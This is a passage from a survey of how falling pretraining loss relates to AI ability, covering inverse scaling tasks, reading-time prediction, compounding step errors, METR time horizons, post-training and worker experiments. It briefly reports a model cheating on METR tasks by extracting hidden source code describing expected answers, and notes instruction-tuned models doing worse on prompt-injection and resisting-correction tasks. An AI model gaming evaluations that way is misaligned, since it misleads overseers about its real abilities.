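| Hindsight Neglect | Fell, then rose | Fell |
| Repetitive Algebra | Rose | Fell in the largest model |

If lower loss causes these declines, they should be steeper in larger models, which reach a lower loss on the same text. They were steeper in the five clear cases. But Michaelov and Bergen plotted accuracy against training tokens and didn't check whether models of different sizes had equal accuracy at equal loss, a check Du and colleagues later made for ordinary tests. They also had only one training run per size. Because they chose tasks that other researchers had already found to get worse with size, their results don't show how often a randomly chosen skill would decline during training.

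McKenzie and colleagues found even less regular curves when they tracked Anthropic's models over 400 billion tokens of training. Accuracy on Modus Tollens flipped several times at every model size, possibly because every question has the same correct answer. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's accuracy fell, recovered and fell again within one training run.

### Predicting how people read

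Language models can get worse at predicting human reading times as their loss falls. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, which is the same as a model's loss on that word. People take longer to read words with high surprisal, so psychologists use language models to predict reading times. Early studies found that better models gave better predictions. But Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that among thirteen models from the GPT-Neo and OPT families, those with lower perplexity predicted reading times less well.

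In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) looked for the turning point. They used checkpoints of the Pythia models and two sets of reading times, one from 181 people reading stories and one from ten people reading newspaper editorials. For most of the models, the fit to reading times was best after about two billion training tokens and then got worse. When they plotted the fit against perplexity, models of different sizes fell on one continuous curve. This supports the idea that a reversal depends on loss, regardless of model size, more strongly than the prize tasks do.

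Oh and Schuler suggest that models become too good at predicting rare words, such as names, which still slow people down. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out data leakage, the possibility that the models had seen the test passages in training. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading speed depends mostly on simple word statistics. People usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word the first time they read it, which may be too short to take in the full meaning of the sentence so far. In Michaelov and Levy's data, a word's overall frequency and how often it follows the previous word tracked reading time better than counts of longer sequences did. The Pythia models also fitted reading times best at about the point in training when their predictions were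 closest to these simple counts.

This reversal is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model as a stand-in for a typical reader, but it doesn't mean the model has become less capable. In the guessing experiments by Shlegeris and colleagues, even small models predicted text better than people. A model that keeps improving beyond that point will become less like people.

### Oversized models on knowledge graphs

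Wang, Tan and colleagues found that a model can reason worse when it is too large for the facts it is trained on (*Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, 2025). They trained models on knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "Washington is the capital of the USA". They then tested the models on facts that were missing from the training set but followed from others. For example, if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. The models had to choose the right answer from ten options without writing out any reasoning.

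One graph, from a real database, had 310,116 facts about 14,505 people, places and things. Larger models always had lower loss on the training facts. After long training, however, loss on the missing facts first fell and then rose as model size increased, and accuracy eventually fell too. Wang and colleagues also built artificial graphs and found that the best model size grew in proportion to a measure of how complicated the graph was to search. At the best size, the graph had at most about 0.008 bits of this complexity per parameter.

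The cause was overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. At 1,024 facts per training step, 10,000 steps would go through the real graph about 33 times. Larger models could match the best result if the researchers used a checkpoint from before the overfitting began. This problem differs from the difficulty of fine-tuning a model after very long pretraining.

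The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the link between pretraining loss and ability. The loss on the unseen facts, which corresponds to pretraining loss here, got worse along with the reasoning. The experiment does show that a falling training loss can be misleading when a developer repeats a small dataset many times.

### Recent models and post-training

Recent models do well on many of the prize tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on nine of them. All three models scored above 98 percent on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. But these are reasoning models, which developers have trained further to work through a problem before answering, so their scores don't show whether pretraining alone would have fixed the earlier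 failures.

Results for GPT-4 are more helpful because McKenzie and colleagues received scores for two versions, one of them fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Both versions did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, so RLHF probably did not cause the improvement on those tasks. Both scored below chance on Memo Trap. The comparison is still uncertain because McKenzie and colleagues had no further details about how OpenAI trained either version.

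Post-training can help or hurt. McKenzie and colleagues cite work in which RLHF reversed the tendency of larger models to repeat common misconceptions. But in their own tests, Anthropic's RLHF models and a fine-tuned series of GPT-3 models declined more steeply on Resisting Correction than models that had only been pretrained. The models that did worst on Prompt Injection also came from these two series, perhaps because they had become better at following instructions and so also followed those they should have ignored.

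Reasoning models can also become less accurate when they reason for longer. Gema and colleagues added irrelevant mathematics to simple questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent. Most of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks showed no such decline. Because the decline came from longer reasoning by the same model, it isn't evidence about lower pretraining loss.

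Smaller models still sometimes beat larger ones. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) studied open models that process images and text and found 375 cases in which a smaller model did better than a larger one on a particular kind of question. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 of these cases, and the larger one pulled ahead in 101. The 375 cases were a minority of all comparisons. The models also differed in training data, so lower loss may not have caused the reversals.

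### How common reversals are and whether anyone can foresee them

The contest can't be used to estimate how common inverse scaling is, because entrants searched for it to win prize money. Even so, only 11 of the 99 entries won a prize. Lourie and colleagues observed several kinds of irregular scaling on ordinary tests, including falling scores.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how often larger models do worse than smaller ones on individual problems. The share ranged across tests from 3.9 percent in a set of science and mathematics exams to 11.3 percent in BoolQ. On these problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66.1 percent and larger ones 41.5 percent. The gap is partly due to selection, since the researchers picked out the problems on which larger models did worse. The comparison is also between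 model sizes, so it doesn't show how often falling loss alone causes a decline.

One can often guess where a reversal might occur by looking for a familiar phrase that conflicts with an instruction, a popular false belief, or an easier question that resembles the real one. Predicting when a decline will begin or end is much harder. McKenzie and colleagues expected distractor tasks and tasks with misleading examples to be the most likely to recover with scale. PaLM improved on both tasks with misleading examples, but it recovered on only two of the four distractor tasks, no better than on the four tasks that involve memorised text. Michaelov and Bergen also found that the proposed causes didn't distinguish the tasks that declined during training from those that didn't.

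Forecasters can expect a model with lower loss to do better on most tasks, but not all. The exceptions matter most when users rely on a model to follow unusual instructions or reject common mistakes. Developers need to test these abilities directly in each new model, even when its loss and most other scores have improved.

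## From accuracy on one step to success on long tasks

A long task has many steps, so a small gain in accuracy on each step can let a model complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that slow progress in loss and on short tests may therefore hide fast progress on long tasks.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't imply that longer tasks take little extra compute. If errors on single steps fell only as fast as the reducible loss, each doubling of task length would take 49 to 88 times the compute. Measured task lengths have grown much faster than that. Post-training, step-by-step reasoning and tools probably account for much of the difference.

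### How errors compound

Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that a model gets one step right. Suppose that p is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that any error ruins the task. As with all-or-nothing scoring of short answers, the model then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The number of steps it completes with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p

| Step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80 percent of the time |
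|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When the error rate per step, e = 1 − p, is small, a model completes tasks of about 0.69/e steps half the time, so halving the error rate doubles the length it can manage. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to a single-step score but makes that length ten times as long. The effect is weak at low accuracy, where going from 50 to 60 percent increases the length only from 1 step to 1.4.

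### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a long task when they don't have to plan it or remember any facts. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

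All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. The gains from size didn't seem to shrink as models grew, though each family had at most four sizes, too few for a scaling law. The larger models' extra knowledge can't explain the result, because the prompt supplied all the information they needed. Models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

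Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was wrong more than half the time within 15 turns. By the formula, a model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent would have lasted 69 turns, and lasting 15 turns corresponds to an accuracy of only about 95.5 percent. Accuracy therefore fell as the run went on, contrary to the formula's assumption that p is constant.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy still fell from its starting level, but it fell less in larger models and almost not at all in models with over 200 billion parameters. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, even in those models.

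The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because the model is trained to produce likely text, and text that already contains mistakes is likely to contain more. Larger Codex models may have continued buggy programs with more bugs for the same reason. Better text prediction wouldn't fix this and could make it worse.

Step-by-step reasoning did solve the problem. Alibaba also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models to reason before answering, and in this mode their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to aim for correct answers instead of likely ones. They also didn't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have treated each turn as a fresh start. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers didn't solve the problem.

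Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could complete in one reply. Even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. Among models that used reasoning, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120, all at 80 percent accuracy. By the formula, these lengths correspond to one error in about 9,800, 1,900 and 540 steps. The three models would score almost the same on a test with a few hundred single-step questions. But the models also had different post-training, so the comparison doesn't show what lower pretraining loss contributed.

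Keeping a running total is far simpler than most work. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests of AI agents (models that take actions with tools). They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20 percent of the failures on one test, 33 percent on another and 48 percent on the third. They caution that whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of opinion.

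### When a model reads its own text

Pretraining loss is measured on text that people wrote, so it doesn't show what happens when a model has to continue from its own errors. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this effect by comparing a model's loss on human text with its entropy. Both are averages of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives each token, but entropy is averaged over tokens that the model generates itself. The two would be equal for a perfect model. In practice, entropy rises as the generated text gets longer, and earlier work found that mistakes increase as entropy rises.

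Cao and colleagues had 19 base models, with up to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programs. On articles and stories, the gap between entropy and loss shrank as models grew, with an exponent of only about 0.05. At that rate, halving the gap would take a model a million times as large. For newer model families the exponent was about 0.13, so halving the gap would still take a model about 200 times as large. On code the exponent was about 0.3, so a model ten times as large would have half the gap.

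They explain the slow improvement by the long tail of rare items in text. Suppose that a model goes off track whenever it generates something it saw only once in training. If the item of rank r has a frequency proportional to r^−α, the chance of generating such an item after m training examples is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so more training text keeps bringing in new rare items and the chance barely falls. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured exponent. Three datasets are too few to establish this explanation.

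These results make it doubtful that a lower loss alone keeps long writing on track. They don't contradict the running-total experiment, in which each turn had one right answer. A story can develop in an unexpected way and still work, so higher entropy doesn't always mean failure.

Developers get long, coherent text from models by suppressing unlikely tokens or by training on instructions. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, both methods reduced entropy but raised the loss on human text. A model can therefore become more useful for long outputs while its loss gets worse. They also prove that the entropy can be corrected without raising the loss if models can learn to predict how uncertain a continuation will become, but their procedure is impractical.

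### What each doubling costs

Under the Chinchilla fits, halving the reducible loss takes 49 to 88 times the compute. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, doubling the length of tasks a model can complete would take the same increase in compute, and ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by only 43 to 51 percent. So although small gains in accuracy per step compound into large gains in task length, the returns to compute still diminish.

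Sinha and colleagues show that task length can grow exponentially over time even as the gains in step accuracy shrink. This requires the error rate to halve at regular intervals. If the error rate fell in proportion to reducible loss, it would halve every 19 to 22 months at the 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Ord cites. For task length to double every seven months, the error rate would have to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of effective compute, an exponent about three times as large as the one for reducible loss.

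Step errors could fall that fast, because the steps of a task may depend on tokens whose loss falls much faster than average. A model can also complete longer tasks without making fewer errors if it repairs them. Suppose it gets 1 percent of steps wrong but notices and fixes nine errors out of ten. Then 0.1 percent of steps end in a lasting error, and the length of task the model completes half the time rises from 69 steps to about 690.

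*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that allow such repairs. Agents worked for hours on 71 research and engineering tasks and received feedback on their attempts. Average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100 between an early checkpoint and the end, though the share of models still improving on a task fell from 83 to 48 percent. Each score recorded the best verified solution so far, so a later mistake couldn't lower it. The formula assumes that one error ruins the task, which isn't true of this kind of work.

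### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to do it. For each model, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve relating success rate to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate, usually 50 percent. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the model spends on them, which is usually much shorter. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

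*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and most of the results fell within the earlier margins of error. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded estimates:

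| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, a doubling time of less than five months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

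That is five or six times as fast as the 19 to 22 months calculated from the reducible loss. The trend is strong evidence that models have become much better at long software tasks, but weak evidence of how much the fall in pretraining loss contributed. OpenAI's o1 was its first reasoning model, so post-training was changing too. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent gain to tools such as code interpreters and to the software that runs the models. In the discussion with Tremlett, Ord expected horizons to keep rising partly because developers use more compute on each attempt.

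### A constant rate of failure

Ord has proposed a simple model of these results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If h is the 50 percent time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for compounding errors, with minutes in place of steps. It implies that the 80 percent horizon is about a third of h and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. A model with an h of 40 hours would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 35 minutes.

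Ord's model doesn't fit every measurement. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 percent success but only 27 minutes for 80 percent, where Ord's formula predicts 93 minutes. Gus Hamilton argued in a later essay that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and Ord now finds this fairly convincing. Hamilton's estimates of the 99 percent horizon differ from METR's by a factor of 20, so nobody knows how long a task models can complete with high reliability.

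METR runs each task six times, and the results suggest one reason for the misfit. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all six would succeed on only about 2 percent of tasks. Many failures therefore come from something the model can't do rather than an occasional slip. Fewer slips would let a model complete longer tasks, as the formula describes, but a missing skill can block even a short task.

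### Limits of the tasks

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended, and the margin of error for its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

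The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them, none involve other agents, and mistakes are penalized in only a few. An agent that can retry without penalty may complete much longer tasks than one whose first error has serious consequences. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of people. METR says its times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

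The November update included more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's benchmark with figures from inside AI companies. He puts the 80 percent horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the gap arises because experts do familiar work faster than the people METR timed, by as much as ten times in one estimate Naam mentions. Correcting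 for a tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark horizons three or four times too long for these companies' own work.

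## What released models and experiments with workers show

People who use language models have seen them improve enormously, but each new release changes several things at once. Up to GPT-4, developers mainly increased pretraining compute, and large gains in ability followed. From 2024 on, post-training changed so much that it could account for most of what users noticed. Figures OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that it did, at least until early 2026. Experiments with workers find moderate gains from models trained with more compute, but these experiments don't measure loss.

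### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

The first GPT models are the best evidence in favor of pretraining. Ord, writing for Forethought, estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, which should have roughly halved the reducible loss each time.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) adds that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had many abilities that OpenAI didn't know about until the public tried the models. A developer can't deliberately train a model for an ability it doesn't know about, so these abilities probably came from pretraining.

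Even a large improvement can be hard to demonstrate, though. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who took part in a hackathon to find prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but clear examples were difficult to find.

Post-training also contributed during this period by turning models that continue text into assistants. It typically used about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), but a stage of training that uses little compute can still make a large difference to users.

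### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, released by OpenAI in February 2025, is the clearest later test of what more pretraining does. It used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and did not reason at length before answering. Under the Chinchilla fits, a tenfold increase in compute should cut the reducible loss by 30 to 34 percent, so users should have expected a smaller improvement than those between earlier generations.

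OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares it with GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
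| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and its lead on factual questions fits the earlier evidence that extra parameters help recall. But reinforcement learning had improved a much cheaper model far more on mathematics. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on only 57 to 63 percent of queries, depending on the type.

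This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because GPT-4o was probably several times smaller than GPT-4 but had better post-training, and OpenAI also used new post-training methods on GPT-4.5.

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, uses eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, to estimate what pretraining alone should have achieved. Meta released them within eight months, so its methods probably changed little between them. The post fits the relationship between the models' pretraining compute and test scores, then extends it to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored on or above the trend. The estimate relies on unofficial figures for OpenAI's compute and assumes that the two companies' post-training was about equally effective.

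Many users were nevertheless disappointed by GPT-4.5. Karpathy found everything "a little bit better", but in ways that were hard to pinpoint. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered the model worse at programming than a smaller one from Anthropic. A month and a half after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer API.

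OpenAI's researchers drew a more favourable conclusion. Mark Chen, then its chief research officer, called GPT-4.5 proof that scaling could continue, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. In a discussion transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff say that test loss falls predictably and that lower loss "magically" brings greater intelligence. They credit a small further fall in loss with giving GPT-4.5 more common sense and a better grasp of nuance. The staff, who had built the model, offer no measurement of these qualities.

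These assessments are compatible because GPT-4.5 could be as good as its compute predicted and still disappoint people who had already seen two years of improvements from other sources. Similarly, in the comments on *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025), Ord says he has no reason to think that loss departed from its scaling law, but he thinks the practical gain from a tenfold increase in compute had shrunk.

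Ord gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its loss would keep falling as it trained on more rhymes, but it would hardly become more useful. He suspects that something similar happens once a model has been trained on most books and the only new data left to add is more online comments. GPT-4.5 is some evidence against a strong version of this view, since its scores rose on difficult science and mathematics questions as well as on factual recall.

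### GPT-5 and the problem of attribution

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including programming and search. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller model.

In a rough example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the developer could match that performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving on pretraining is an estimate from limited data and varies between tests.

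Under the Chinchilla fits, a model trained with a tenth of the pretraining compute has 43 to 51 percent more reducible loss. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, better post-training can make up for a gap that large. Loss can therefore predict ability among models with the same post-training but predict it badly when post-training differs.

The total gain can't be cleanly divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning if the two interact. Suppose a weak base model scores 20 percent and a better one 30, and that reinforcement learning raises them to 50 and 75. Better pretraining adds 10 points before reinforcement learning and 25 points after it. Pretraining's share of the 55-point gain from 20 to 75 percent is therefore 18 percent or 45 percent, depending on which change one counts first. Such interactions are plausible, since tmychow cites open-source work in which reinforcement learning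 worked much better on models with more pretraining.

Compute is also hard to assign to a single model. Epoch AI notes that a large model may generate training text for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. The smaller model can therefore benefit from a large pretraining run that users never see.

### What reinforcement learning adds

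Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers at a fixed length, and it can teach the model to make good use of more thinking. Ord argues that most of the gain comes from the longer thinking. In one early comparison, a reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens as its base model, and the extra tokens contributed much more than the improvement at equal length.

His estimate of the returns comes from charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, 100 times as much thinking raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, about half the slope on a logarithmic scale. Going from 20 to 80 percent would therefore take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. This is roughly consistent with a later chart for o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase raised accuracy from 26 to 88 percent.

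Ord then combines this with estimates that a thousandfold increase in thinking is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute.

| What the developer increases | Increase worth about one GPT generation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 100 times |
| Thinking per answer | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning compute | 1,000,000 times |

Reinforcement learning initially used so little compute that developers could scale it up greatly without adding much to the total. Raising it from 1 to 10 percent of pretraining compute increases total training compute by only 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025, and Ord concluded that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly over.

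Ord also expects the gains from reinforcement learning to be narrower. Late in pretraining, each token of text gives a model about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate 10,000 tokens or more before it learns whether its attempt succeeded, and that result gives it at most one bit. Ord calls this an upper limit rather than a measure of learning, and he grants that knowing whether a task succeeded is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. But if he is right, a rise in mathematics scores after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of improvement in a model's other abilities than the same rise after pretraining.

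In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that much of the benefit comes through longer answers but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and each chart has few data points. Methods have also probably improved since then. In one study at a much smaller scale, accuracy rose more than twice as steeply with one reinforcement learning method as with another. Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not have done before, however long they thought.

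The cost of longer thinking also falls quickly. Reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with a model from April 2025 and 5 million with one from December. The later model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, though it suspects that benchmarks overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

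Ord was pessimistic about further training partly because he believed pretraining had stalled. That belief was reasonable in October 2025, but it is no longer true of OpenAI's models.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Until late 2026, outsiders had too few loss figures from closed models to compare loss with ability at the frontier. In November, OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or average loss per token, of 13 base models from GPT-3.5 onward, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, those rates correspond to perplexity falling by about 2 percent and 14 percent a year.

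The period when loss fell slowly is better evidence of what caused the progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. He infers that, apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. METR's time horizons grew from minutes to hours over the same years. Such a small fall in average loss could still include some valuable improvements, but a forecaster who knew only the loss would have missed most of the progress.

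The fast period in 2026 also suggests that ability does not follow loss alone. If it did, progress should have sped up about sevenfold. The doubling time of METR's time horizons shortened only from just under five months to a reported 3.6 months, although METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models well.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the figures as evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still works. The figures support that claim for loss on code, but the cause of the acceleration is less certain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied the research accumulated over that time all at once. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the steep fall is partly a delayed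 catch-up, and extrapolating it for several years would be a mistake.

The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, uncorrected figures could hide some progress after GPT-4. Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. A larger share of code in the training text would also lower the loss on code without an equal gain elsewhere, as Roberts and colleagues found in smaller models.

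OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. They would have to agree on a test text and correct for differences between tokenizers, and the comparison would still leave out the effects of post-training. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) notes that the base models behind GPT, Claude and Gemini aren't openly available, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

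Magic, a company that develops programming models, published its own losses on three kinds of held-out text.

| Training compute (operations) | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10²¹ | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| about 10²² | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| about 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| about 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

The last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss, measured in bits per byte, by 4 percent on code, 6 percent on papers and 9 percent on mathematical reasoning. This gives some support to the idea that late gains include reasoning, though the three kinds of text may have very different entropy floors, and some of the gain on mathematics could come from notation and familiar phrasing. The company also claims to match a leading open base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. These are a developer's own results,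 and lower loss on mathematical text doesn't establish how many problems the model can solve.

### Experiments with workers

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the economist Ali Merali measured whether better models help people do their jobs, which neither loss nor test scores measure. In a preregistered experiment, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks, each either unaided or with one of 13 language models that differed in training compute. For each tenfold increase in compute, translators finished 12.3 percent faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and their earnings per minute, including bonuses for quality, rose by 16.1 percent. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much speed as more skilled ones.

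A hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss. If the time savings compound, the same increase would cut the time for a task by about 23 percent. That is large enough for a translator to notice, but proportionally much smaller than the fall in reducible loss.

Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2025) extended the method to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. Each year of progress in models cut the time a task took by about 8 percent. Merali attributes 56 percent of this gain to compute and 44 percent to better algorithms. The gains were larger on analytical tasks than on tasks that required the model to use tools over several steps.

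Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that some models help workers more than others. The experiments don't show why, because the models trained with more compute also tended to be newer and to have better training text and post-training. A cleaner experiment would give workers models of several sizes from one developer, all with the same training text and post-training, and report each model's loss. The tasks were also short, so the results may not apply to projects that take days, where a small gain in reliability could matter more.

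### Signs that scaling has stopped paying

If the scaling law itself failed, a model's loss would be higher than smaller runs had predicted. Developers can check this during a run. Outsiders would need each model's compute as well as its loss, so a chart of loss against release date isn't enough. The flat stretch in OpenAI's figures could mean that extra compute had stopped helping, or equally that the company was training smaller models to the same loss at lower cost.

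Loss could also fall as predicted without improving a model's skills, as in Ord's nursery rhyme example. To detect this, a developer could give two base models the same post-training and test both on new problems from many fields. If the model with lower loss were better only at recalling obscure facts, further pretraining on the same kind of text would have little value for most users. GPT-4.5 did not show this pattern, but its post-training differed from earlier models'.

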